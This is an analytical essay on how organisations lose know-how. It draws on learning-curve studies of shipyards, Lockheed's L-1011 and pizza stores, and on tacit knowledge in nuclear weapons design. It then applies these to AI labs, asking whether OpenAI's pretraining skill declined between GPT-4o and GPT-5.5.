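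Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed old experience to count for less, and most later researchers have used some version of their formula:

$$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t-1), \qquad c(t) = A\,K(t)^{-b}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of experience, $q$ is output in a given month, and $\lambda$ is the retention rate. The cost of one unit is $c$, often measured in hours of labour, $A$ is a constant, and $b$ sets how strongly experience lowers the cost. If $\lambda$ is 1, no experience is lost and $K$ is total past output. If $\lambda$ is 0, only last month's output counts.

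As an illustration, take $\lambda = 0.96$ a month and $b = 0.32$. The retention rate is Benkard's estimate for Lockheed, and the exponent is the one that gives Wright's 20% curve. After a year without output:

$$\frac{K(12)}{K(0)} = 0.96^{12} \approx 0.61, \qquad \frac{c(12)}{c(0)} = 0.61^{-0.32} \approx 1.17$$

The organisation has kept about 61% of its experience, and each unit costs about 17% more. Cost rises by much less than experience falls because $b$ is small. With Benkard's own estimate of $b$, 0.63, unit cost would rise by 36% over the same year.

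$\lambda$ and $b$ are hard to estimate separately, because a factory that learns quickly and forgets some of what it learns can look just like one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing. In Benkard's example, the same data would fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Researchers can tell which is right only if production slumps and recovers.

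The formula also implies a slow recovery. At a steady output, experience levels off at $q/(1-\lambda)$, which is 25 months' worth of production when $\lambda$ is 0.96, and any gap from that level shrinks by only 4% a month. If a factory at that level stopped for a year and then returned to its old rate of output, its costs would still be about 9% above normal a year after restarting. Actual recovery may be faster, because the formula leaves out the fact that people usually relearn a skill faster than beginners learn it.

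### Ships, airliners and pizzas

American shipyards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, in huge numbers during the Second World War. The design changed so little that researchers have often used the yards to study learning. Argote and colleagues compared data from several yards and found that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly. Total past output, the usual measure of experience, therefore greatly overstated how much knowledge the yards retained.

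Their estimate is a loss of 15% to 25% a month, according to César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge and is quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a shipyard would keep only 3% to 14% of its experience after a year without production. With $b$ at 0.32, its next ship would then take two to three times as much labour as the last one before the break.

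Thompson later went back to the original records in the National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships that each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship will need more hours, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch could mistake the extra hours for forgetting. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) reports much smaller rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero".

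Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure for the rate of knowledge loss as 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at the top of the range. At 3% a month, the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year, and Thompson did not rule out that it would lose none.

The most detailed evidence of forgetting comes from Benkard's study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed gave him data on the labour hours spent on individual planes, with complete figures for 238 of the 250 it built between 1970 and 1984. Airline demand was erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output ranged from 4 planes a year to 42.

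At first the hours fell as a learning curve would predict. Plane number 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first plane took. Then the hours rose again, which should not happen if experience only accumulates. The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but the whole series badly. When Benkard added a retention rate to the equation, it explained more than three-quarters of the variation that had been unexplained.

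Benkard's preferred estimate was a monthly retention rate of 0.96, with a standard error of only 0.003. He thought this was a lot of forgetting and looked for reasons. A worker could spend four weeks on a single assembly, so workers repeated some tasks only rarely. Lockheed also laid people off in slumps and often couldn't rehire them, and the union contract made each departure more disruptive. Obsolescence can explain little of the loss, because Lockheed rarely changed its methods once production was under way.

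Benkard also measured how much experience carried over between two versions of the plane. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500 in the same plants as the original. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for cargo and galleys. Benkard gave each version its own stock of experience and let production of one add something to the other:

$$K_A(t) = \lambda K_A(t-1) + q_A(t-1) + \theta\, q_B(t-1)$$

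If $\theta$ were 1, Lockheed would learn as much about building version A from a plane of version B as from another version A. Benkard's estimate was about 0.70, so the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the original type would have. This is surprisingly little transfer between such similar planes, and he treats 70% as an upper limit for transfer between entirely different aircraft. The estimate of $\theta$ is less certain than that of the retention rate, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 as he changed the other variables in the equation.

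The pace of production also mattered. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built the same number of planes, all of one version, at 40 a year instead of 20, each would have taken 13% less labour on average, because less experience would have faded between one plane and the next.

Small businesses also lose know-how. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in south-western Pennsylvania, run by 10 franchise owners, with weekly data over a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that experience faded rapidly. Benkard describes the retention rate in his own study as much higher than the rates in the pizza and Liberty ship studies. Staff turnover is a more likely cause of the pizza stores' fast losses than new technology, which is unlikely to explain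 them over 18 months. Benkard describes turnover as relatively high in these stores, as it was in shipbuilding and aircraft production.

### The case against forgetting

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, challenge the aircraft evidence. Two of them had been economists at McDonnell Douglas who worked on the costs of the MD-80, a smaller airliner, so they knew how slowdowns in production affected the assembly line. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that they began with strikes, which interrupt the ordinary workers' practice without changing the product. For both the MD-80 and the L-1011, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and soon returned to normal.

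Kleiner and colleagues then looked for other reasons why costs might rise when a factory speeds up after a slump. Suppliers may be short of parts. Airlines with grounded planes may also demand parts from unfinished aircraft on the assembly line, which then have to wait for replacements. When they added parts shortages, strikes and grounded planes to the equation, it matched the MD-80's costs closely without assuming any forgetting. They had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and used a stand-in, but there too forgetting mattered much less than Benkard had found.

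The strikes are a weaker test of forgetting than they look. Supervisors and managers took over the strikers' jobs, so the people who knew the line best stayed in practice, and most of the strikers presumably came back to the work they had left. The L-1011 strike also lasted only about three months. With the illustrative values above, the forgetting formula predicts that a stoppage of that length would raise costs by just 4%, which is roughly consistent with the small bump observed. The strikes show that an organisation can get through a short stoppage easily if it keeps its people, but they are much less informative about a slump in which the company lays workers off and later has to train new ones.

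Parts shortages are the stronger objection. A factory speeding up after a slump tends to have new workers and missing parts in the same months, and total hours per plane cannot show which of the two caused the delay. Records of who did each task and how long it took would help settle this, as they did for the ambulance crews.

Some organisations seem to lose no know-how. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) uses 461 weeks of data from a factory that makes high-technology hardware components in a developing country. Two of the researchers, Epple and Argote, had also worked on the original Liberty ship study, so they had little reason to favour a finding of no forgetting. They estimated weekly retention at 1.001, where 1 means no loss, with a standard error of 0.002. This estimate is compatible with a loss of up to about 14%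 a year, but not with Lockheed's 39%.

This is all the more striking because the factory's products kept changing. Customers expected a better version of its main product roughly every 6 to 18 months. Productivity improved when the factory made several generations at once, partly because it could quickly apply lessons from the older ones to the newer ones. But Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer of learning between the main product and the factory's other products, and making special versions for individual buyers lowered productivity.

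Demand grew throughout those years, so the factory had no slump like Lockheed's, which makes forgetting harder to detect. If output grows by a constant percentage, total experience and experience after forgetting grow in proportion to each other, and their effects can't be separated in the data. The narrow margin of error suggests that output varied enough to avoid the worst of this problem. But production never stopped for long, so the effect of a long stop on the factory's know-how remains untested.

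### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the published retention rates into the share of experience that would be left after a year without output. This assumes that experience fades at a constant rate, and none of these studies tested that assumption on an organisation that was idle for a year.

| Setting | Source | Retention | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote and colleagues | 75–85% a month, as Hidalgo reports it | 3–14% |
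| Liberty ships, archive records | Thompson | 94–97% a month, as Hidalgo reports it, or possibly 100% | 48–69%, or possibly all |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 96% a month | 61% |
| Ambulance crews | David and Brachet | 70% a quarter | 24% |
| Hardware components | Egelman and colleagues | 100% a week | All |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in the data researchers had. Thompson's estimate of forgetting for the Liberty ships fell once he had better records, and Kleiner and colleagues found a smaller role for forgetting at Lockheed once they accounted for parts shortages. Egelman and colleagues warn that workers sometimes apply a habit from one product to another where it does not belong, and that the lost productivity can look like forgetting. In all these cases, a factor left out of the equation would have been counted as forgetting, which is a good reason to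 suspect that the highest published rates are too high.

At least some of the measured forgetting is real, not an error in the equations. The ambulance study has unusually detailed controls, including the type of injury and the hour of the call, and still finds rapid loss. Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant depreciation and two that found little or none.

The rest of the spread probably reflects real differences between organisations. Benkard noted that the three industries in which researchers had by then found forgetting (aircraft, ships and franchises) were all labour-intensive, relied on skills that individual workers built up, and had high turnover. In industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, by contrast, engineers mostly learn by adjusting the production process, and the improvements stay in the plant when they leave. The components factory's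 formal training system sorted production steps into three categories by how much skill and judgement they required. The factory may have lost so little know-how because it had already put much of its experience into procedures, although Egelman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### How far this applies to AI labs

A retention rate of 96% a month is a poor guide to how fast know-how is lost in AI. It comes from one factory with an unusual union contract, and other researchers dispute it even for that factory.

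An AI lab also makes a few large products that keep changing, instead of many similar ones. Benkard had data on 238 planes. At three big pretraining runs a year, a single lab would need about 80 years to produce as many data points, and by then almost nothing about the runs would be comparable.

It isn't clear what to count as output. A lab that has done thousands of small trials but hasn't attempted a large run for two years has enormous experience if every training run adds one unit to $K$, and almost none if only the largest runs count. The right way to count depends on how much small trials teach a team about large runs, which is the same kind of quantity as Benkard's $\theta$. Nobody has estimated it for AI. The earlier examples of faults that appeared only at larger scale suggest that it is well below 1, although checks such as changing the last word of a passage work at any size.

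Cost is also the wrong measure. Chips account for so much of the expense of a big training run that a lab would hardly notice if its next one took 17% more of its engineers' time, but it would care a great deal if a hidden bug made the model worse. The formula describes a smooth rise in the labour needed to finish a plane, and every plane in the data was eventually finished. A training run can fail altogether, or finish on time and still produce a disappointing model.

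A constant retention rate is a reasonable approximation for a factory with thousands of workers, where somebody is always leaving, but it suits a small team less well. If six people hold most of a lab's knowledge of pretraining, a year may pass with no departures, and then two of them may leave in the same month. David and Brachet's framework allows for this, since experience drops suddenly whenever someone leaves. For a small group, a list of who knows what would probably be more useful than an average rate of forgetting.

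An AI lab could lose more or less of its know-how than Lockheed did. Its engineers have already turned many lessons into code and automatic checks, which stay when people leave. But they practise some tasks even less often than Lockheed's workers did, and the field changes much faster than the L-1011 production line did. Post-training, with its frequent releases and many repeated tasks, is more like the industries in these studies than pretraining, which is closer to a series of separate projects.

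Gaps between projects may do less damage than an interruption in the middle of one. Lockheed twice moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane. Benkard reports that the move during a production run was disastrous, while the move between runs had minimal effects. This evidence is only a footnote about one aircraft, but it suggests that the timing of a stop matters as well as its length. Nuclear weapons design is a closer comparison for pretraining than any factory, because both involve a small group of specialists making a few complicated products with long gaps between them.

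## The precedent of nuclear weapons design

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that nobody has written down, as well as the physics in textbooks. If all design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, that judgement would die with the people who had it. A country could still build nuclear weapons afterwards, but it would partly have to reinvent them. This contradicts the common assumption that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because any country could use the published physics to build them again, even if every arsenal were destroyed.

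MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines*. The article argues that designers learn by working for years beside older designers and by comparing their predictions with the results of explosive tests. These skills fade without practice, and documents can't fully record them. So a long enough break, perhaps two generations, would leave behind diagrams and computer programs but nobody with the experience to use them well. The article compares this to archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. Their tools may look right, but the archaeologists can't be sure that they work the stone as their ancestors did.

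### The first bomb

Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943. Some leading physicists expected its job to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, arguing that the only hard part would be producing the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design.

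Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory's technical staff numbered around 3,000. The physics had been mostly sound, but the laboratory had to learn how to shape unfamiliar metals and cast explosives more precisely than any army had ever needed. In 1944 it also discovered that plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had tested earlier. One of the planned bombs would not work with this plutonium, so the laboratory had to abandon that design. The two researchers concluded in The Independent that technological skill had been just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

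This shows that building a bomb was much harder than the physicists thought. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that Los Alamos may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, although they think the historical record suggests otherwise.

### What the designers said

The two also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers were using programs of up to a million lines on some of the world's fastest computers. The designers said even these programs left out important physics, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They adjusted the programs to match past tests. But a test mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened in the explosion, so several models could fit the same test,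 and a designer had to judge which to trust for the next weapon.

One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because "it's too dynamic". Interviewees said a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Their estimates of the number of experienced US designers in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

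Designers used the same judgement to help the factories. Some of a weapon's thousands of parts inevitably got scratched, and discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much. The factories instead sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each scratch mattered. Livermore, the second American design laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

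Many of these people had a reason to stress the importance of experience, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists didn't claim their programs were enough. This makes it less likely that the designers were just defending their jobs. But the interviews record what designers believed about their own judgement, not how much better they predicted test results than a newcomer would have. Nearly all of them had also worked on compact modern warheads, in which small changes can determine whether the weapon works. Older, bulkier designs were less sensitive to such changes.

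### Other countries' programmes

If written knowledge were enough, the countries that followed the United States should have needed much less time. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
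| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | 3 |

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet spies a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Soviet scientists and engineers still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". He asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

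Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory and could list the bomb's components clearly, but they did not know how to make all of them. In 1944 planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to work on both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 it had over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working on weapons.

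Money and equipment did not remove the problem either. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official said that having the recipe doesn't mean you can "make a cake on the first try". Iraq began working on a bomb in the mid-1970s, bought much of the equipment from Western companies and obtained relevant software, but it still had no weapon by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

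These histories are seriously flawed as evidence about design skill because every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour than designing the bomb. The countries also differed in budget and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design takes on its own.

Some of the record also counts against their argument. As far as they could tell, every foreign programme succeeded in its first test, including those of France and China, which had no experienced designers to learn from. The early failures were at Livermore, whose staff had access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, were duds, and one left the bomb tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so its failures may have been due as much to ambitious designs as to inexperience.

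Three of the four later countries also moved to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less at that stage. They add that a country rebuilding its arsenal, unlike the first designers, would know that the weapons work, and could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. They could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon would need far less skill than any government programme had used. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that it would, though he later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to hands-on experience.

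### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had already tested directly what newcomers could do. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how, in 1964, the laboratory recruited three physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons. It asked them to design a bomb using only unclassified information. Officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "nth" to get the bomb, could do the same.

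The three worked part-time for three years. They began in the university library, where they found a lot of useful material that the American government had published to promote civilian nuclear power. When they wanted to run an experiment, they wrote a description of it, which an intermediary passed to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. They submitted their design in 1967. After a long wait and a lecture tour of government agencies, a Livermore designer told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

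This is strong evidence that a few capable people can produce a basic design without years of apprenticeship. Nautilus goes further and concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear power was getting plutonium or enriched uranium, not scientific know-how. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because nobody built the bomb. The three did not have to machine the metal or manufacture the explosives, tasks that caused much of the Soviet and British teams' trouble.

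The three also had unusually good help with their experiments, because experts told them the results. A real newcomer would have to build the apparatus, work out whether a strange result came from the design or from a faulty instrument, and perhaps start again. An expert's opinion also had to take the place of the final test. The three knew from the beginning that a bomb was possible, which one of them later called their big advantage over the scientists of the 1940s.

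Dennis took a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal in 2013. He argued that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a country from getting nuclear weapons, but will make its programme fail more often in the early stages, cost more and take longer. Even a delay is valuable to governments trying to prevent the spread of weapons. He also pointed out that in most countries the knowledge did not really pass from one team to another, and each team had to work it out again.

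According to Dennis, the amount of tacit knowledge a task needs can also fall over time. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, companies built the method into a machine, and laboratories only had to train people to use the machine. Losing a skill in this way may do no harm.

### After the tests stopped

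The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, which let researchers see what happened to skill in weapons design afterwards. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) is an anthropological study of Los Alamos. During the Cold War, preparing a single test there took between six months and five years, and several projects were always under way at once. Newcomers learned by working on them with experienced staff, who in turn learned from the tests whether their own judgment was still right. When testing ended, the laboratory lost its main way of training people as well as its main source of data.

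An earlier pause in testing suggests what might go wrong. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left towards the end. People who were there told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the remaining designers increasingly trusted their computer programs, because there were no tests to check them against. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. They had become overconfident during the pause, though not necessarily less skilled.

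After 1992 the government spent heavily on substitutes for nuclear tests. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, the laboratories used computer simulations, experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of ageing weapons and data from old tests. They still had to certify every year that the weapons would work. The government also wanted to be able to resume testing within two to three years, so it ran training exercises and kept a list of retirees it could call back.

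*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how hard it was for the United States to stay ready to test nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, Congress was worried about losing expertise and commissioned several reviews, which found that the laboratories had trouble attracting and keeping senior staff. By 2021, a study from Johns Hopkins University had concluded that the United States would struggle to meet its own deadlines for a test. The old test teams had dispersed, and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, had said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

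That supports the 1995 argument less than it appears to, because it concerns a narrower skill than weapons design. An underground test requires about 15 specialties, including drilling, containment and chemistry, and part of the difficulty is that the equipment needs replacing. The laboratories continued to study and repair weapons throughout. It is hard to know how well their judgement has held up, because the annual certification relies on the simulations and experts whose reliability is in question.

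In Ritchie's summary, Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke treat stewardship as a repair of the whole system that produced knowledge about weapons. The government had to rebuild facilities, reorganise the laboratories around simulation, and give the staff a convincing reason for the work. On this account, expertise depends on an organisation as well as on individual experts and their apprentices, and an organisation can change how it produces knowledge without losing all its existing knowledge. But this takes constant effort and a great deal of money, even when the aim is only to keep existing weapons as they are.

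### How well the comparison fits AI

MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a break of two generations, in which everyone who knew how to design a weapon would retire or die. A pause of a year or two in AI training would be more like the nuclear testing pause that began in 1958. Most of the people would still be available, and overconfidence might be as big a problem as lost skill, because a lab that spent the pause predicting the results of large runs from small ones could not check its predictions against a large run.

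Secrecy makes it harder to tell how much weapons knowledge was tacit. British scientists had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so they repeated some experiments whose results had already been recorded. Governments also tried to keep designers from moving between programmes. AI engineers can change employers, and some developers publish complete training recipes, though usually not for their best models. A new AI team should therefore have to rediscover less than a new weapons programme did.

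Trials are also much easier to run in AI. A weapons designer who can't test has to rely on simulations and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. An AI team that can't do a large training run can still do a small one with real data, real chips and most of the same code. The main danger is a fault that appears only at full size, like the plutonium problem of 1944 or the collapse of Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model.

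AI engineers may take longer than weapons designers to notice that something has gone wrong, but they have a better chance of finding the cause. Everyone could see that Livermore's first bomb had failed. Finding out why a bomb failed was harder, because the explosion destroyed nearby sensors and the designers couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them without spoiling the device. A language model's faults can stay hidden, but engineers can record what happens at every training step, go back to a saved copy and repeat the same steps with one thing changed. They can therefore turn more of their experience into explicit rules and automatic checks than weapons designers could.

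AI labs can also preserve more of their know-how in files than weapons designers can. To build a weapon from a blueprint, factory workers have to fill gaps in the instructions, and over time suppliers close and replacement materials are never quite the same. Training code carries out the manufacturing process itself, and a computer can run it again without a skilled machinist. A stored model doesn't decay as a warhead does, and a lab can use it to produce training data or help write code for its successor. Old code still needs maintenance, though, and it rarely records why the team rejected the alternatives.

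How much know-how a pause could destroy depends mostly on how many organisations have it. The United States had two laboratories designing warheads and, even at the peak in the 1970s, only about 80 fully experienced designers. An AI company's knowledge of pretraining may depend on even fewer people. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all train large models, so knowledge lost at one company probably survives at another. A single company could lose its skill through neglect, much as a weapons laboratory could, but the whole field would lose it only if nearly all of these companies stopped training at the same time, for long enough that their engineers settled into other careers.

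## Did OpenAI lose pretraining skill after GPT-4o?

OpenAI is the most obvious possible example of a frontier lab losing know-how. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and then seems to have built most of its flagship models on the same base model for well over a year. Meanwhile, Google overtook it in pretraining, and in 2025 OpenAI spent months strengthening its pretraining team. From outside, it looks as if OpenAI got worse at pretraining because it stopped practising.

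But OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in the middle of the supposed gap. At most, it neglected pretraining for a while, so its history can't show what happens to a team that stops pretraining altogether.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

OpenAI had begun to shift its attention to reasoning models before GPT-4o came out. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and labs make them by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model. Mark Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that OpenAI's bet on them was more than two years old and had been very unpopular, because pretraining and ordinary post-training were both going well. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen recalled the objection as "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea.

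The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines that autumn declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from ever larger pretraining runs.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On launch day, Chen told Kantrowitz that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" (*OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*). Many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

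Comparing GPT-4.5 with Claude 3.6 on coding is a poor test of OpenAI's pretraining. Anthropic's Sonnet models were improving at the time with almost no change in pretraining loss, so Claude 3.6 probably got much of its coding ability from training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so OpenAI could have pretrained it well and still ended up with the weaker product.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

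Google released Gemini 3 that November, and it ranked first on nearly all the main benchmarks. Altman told staff in a memo that Google had been doing "excellent work recently", especially in pretraining. The Decoder, summarising a news report about the memo, said OpenAI had struggled to make progress in pretraining, and that some improvements meant for GPT-5 had stopped working as the model got bigger. OpenAI was now developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix bugs in its pretraining. Shallots grow badly in peat, so the name was probably a joke about the problems with OpenAI's pretraining.

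In early December, The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had another new model, codenamed Garlic. Chen had told colleagues that Garlic compared well with Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on OpenAI's own tests of coding and reasoning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model*, Garlic included bug fixes from Shallotpeat's pretraining, and OpenAI had trained it on a much smaller dataset than GPT-4.5.

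Most people took GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026, as OpenAI's recovery. OpenAI had codenamed it Spud, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). It set records on several important benchmarks and led Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, with a score of 82.7%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* noted that it was also bad at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

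### Which models had new pretraining

OpenAI does not publish a family tree of its models, so outsiders have to piece one together. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains had therefore come from post-training alone. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

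AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a different list, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as three separate base models. The group calls its reconstruction a best guess. The disagreement over GPT-4.1 is hard to settle because a lab can continue training an old base model on newer text, a stage called mid-training. The resulting model includes information about more recent events and may behave quite differently, even though the lab never repeated the main pretraining run.

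| Model | Released | New pretraining run? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Both reconstructions treat it as a base model |
| o1 and o3 | 2024–2025 | Probably not | Kourabi and Patel |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes, certainly | OpenAI staff described the run in public |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Disputed | AI Futures Project lists it as a separate base |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably not | Kourabi and Patel |
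| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Unclear | Possible link to Garlic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes, almost certainly | OpenAI's president said so |

In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that he thought of Spud (GPT-5.5) "as a new base, as a new pretrain". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* says that OpenAI had not retrained a base model from scratch since GPT-4.5. If that is right, no model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had a completely new base, whatever OpenAI did to update them.

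GPT-5.2's origin is the hardest to determine. The Information guessed that OpenAI would release Garlic as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 turned out to be Spud, which suggests that Garlic was GPT-5.2. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only about two weeks after Chen's remarks to colleagues, very little time to finish a model still in development. Garlic may instead have gone into a later release, or none at all. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence what became of Garlic or Shallotpeat.

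### What Chen and SemiAnalysis claimed

The strongest public claim about a gap in OpenAI's pretraining comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since GPT-4o, OpenAI's top researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed" as a new frontier model.

The claim is true only if GPT-4.5 counts as a failure or its release as too limited. OpenAI completed GPT-4.5 at full scale, gave it to subscribers on its most expensive plan on the first day, and planned to extend it to the Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans a week later. The claim also doesn't cover any models that OpenAI trained but didn't release. Patel and his co-authors were writing about Google's TPU chips. They mentioned OpenAI's gap to show how hard large pretraining runs are, and did not say that OpenAI had forgotten how to do them.

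Less than six weeks later, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI "has now fixed their pretraining problems". They did not explain in that passage what the problems had been, and GPT-5.5 was more than three months away. SemiAnalysis has good sources in the industry, but readers could not yet check the claim.

Chen came closest to an admission when he told Core Memory, a few days after Gemini 3 came out, that OpenAI had been "specifically supercharging our pre-training efforts for the last half year". He said OpenAI could now compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining, and credited "building that muscle of pre-training", putting together a "superstar team", and giving every important part of pretraining enough emphasis.

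The comparison to building muscle could describe a skill OpenAI had lost or one it had never developed enough. In that answer, Chen talked about staffing and priorities. He did not say that OpenAI had once been better at pretraining, or that anyone had forgotten anything. He also had good reason to describe the problem as one OpenAI had already dealt with, since a rival had just overtaken the company and Meta was trying to hire its researchers.

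Press coverage does not go much further. The Decoder wrote about struggles and bugs but did not mention lost skill. The Information also wrote that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, and another of its pages dated the trouble to "the last 12 months", which would mean it began around the end of 2024. That date is only a rough guide, because the phrase comes from a short staff introduction to an AI-written analysis.

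### Scarce chips

OpenAI may simply have had better uses for its chips than pretraining. If so, we would expect it to have pretrained smaller models while chips were scarce, made progress in other ways, and returned to large runs once it had more chips or the alternatives became expensive.

You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. To continue the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations of pretraining. You estimates that this would have required at least 200,000 chips, and Transformer concludes that the run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, so You thinks such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

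A second calculation in the same article gives a much higher figure. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would need:

$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 100}{3} \approx 830{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

OpenAI did not have that many. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but under either one, a normal step up in pretraining was infeasible or very expensive in 2025.

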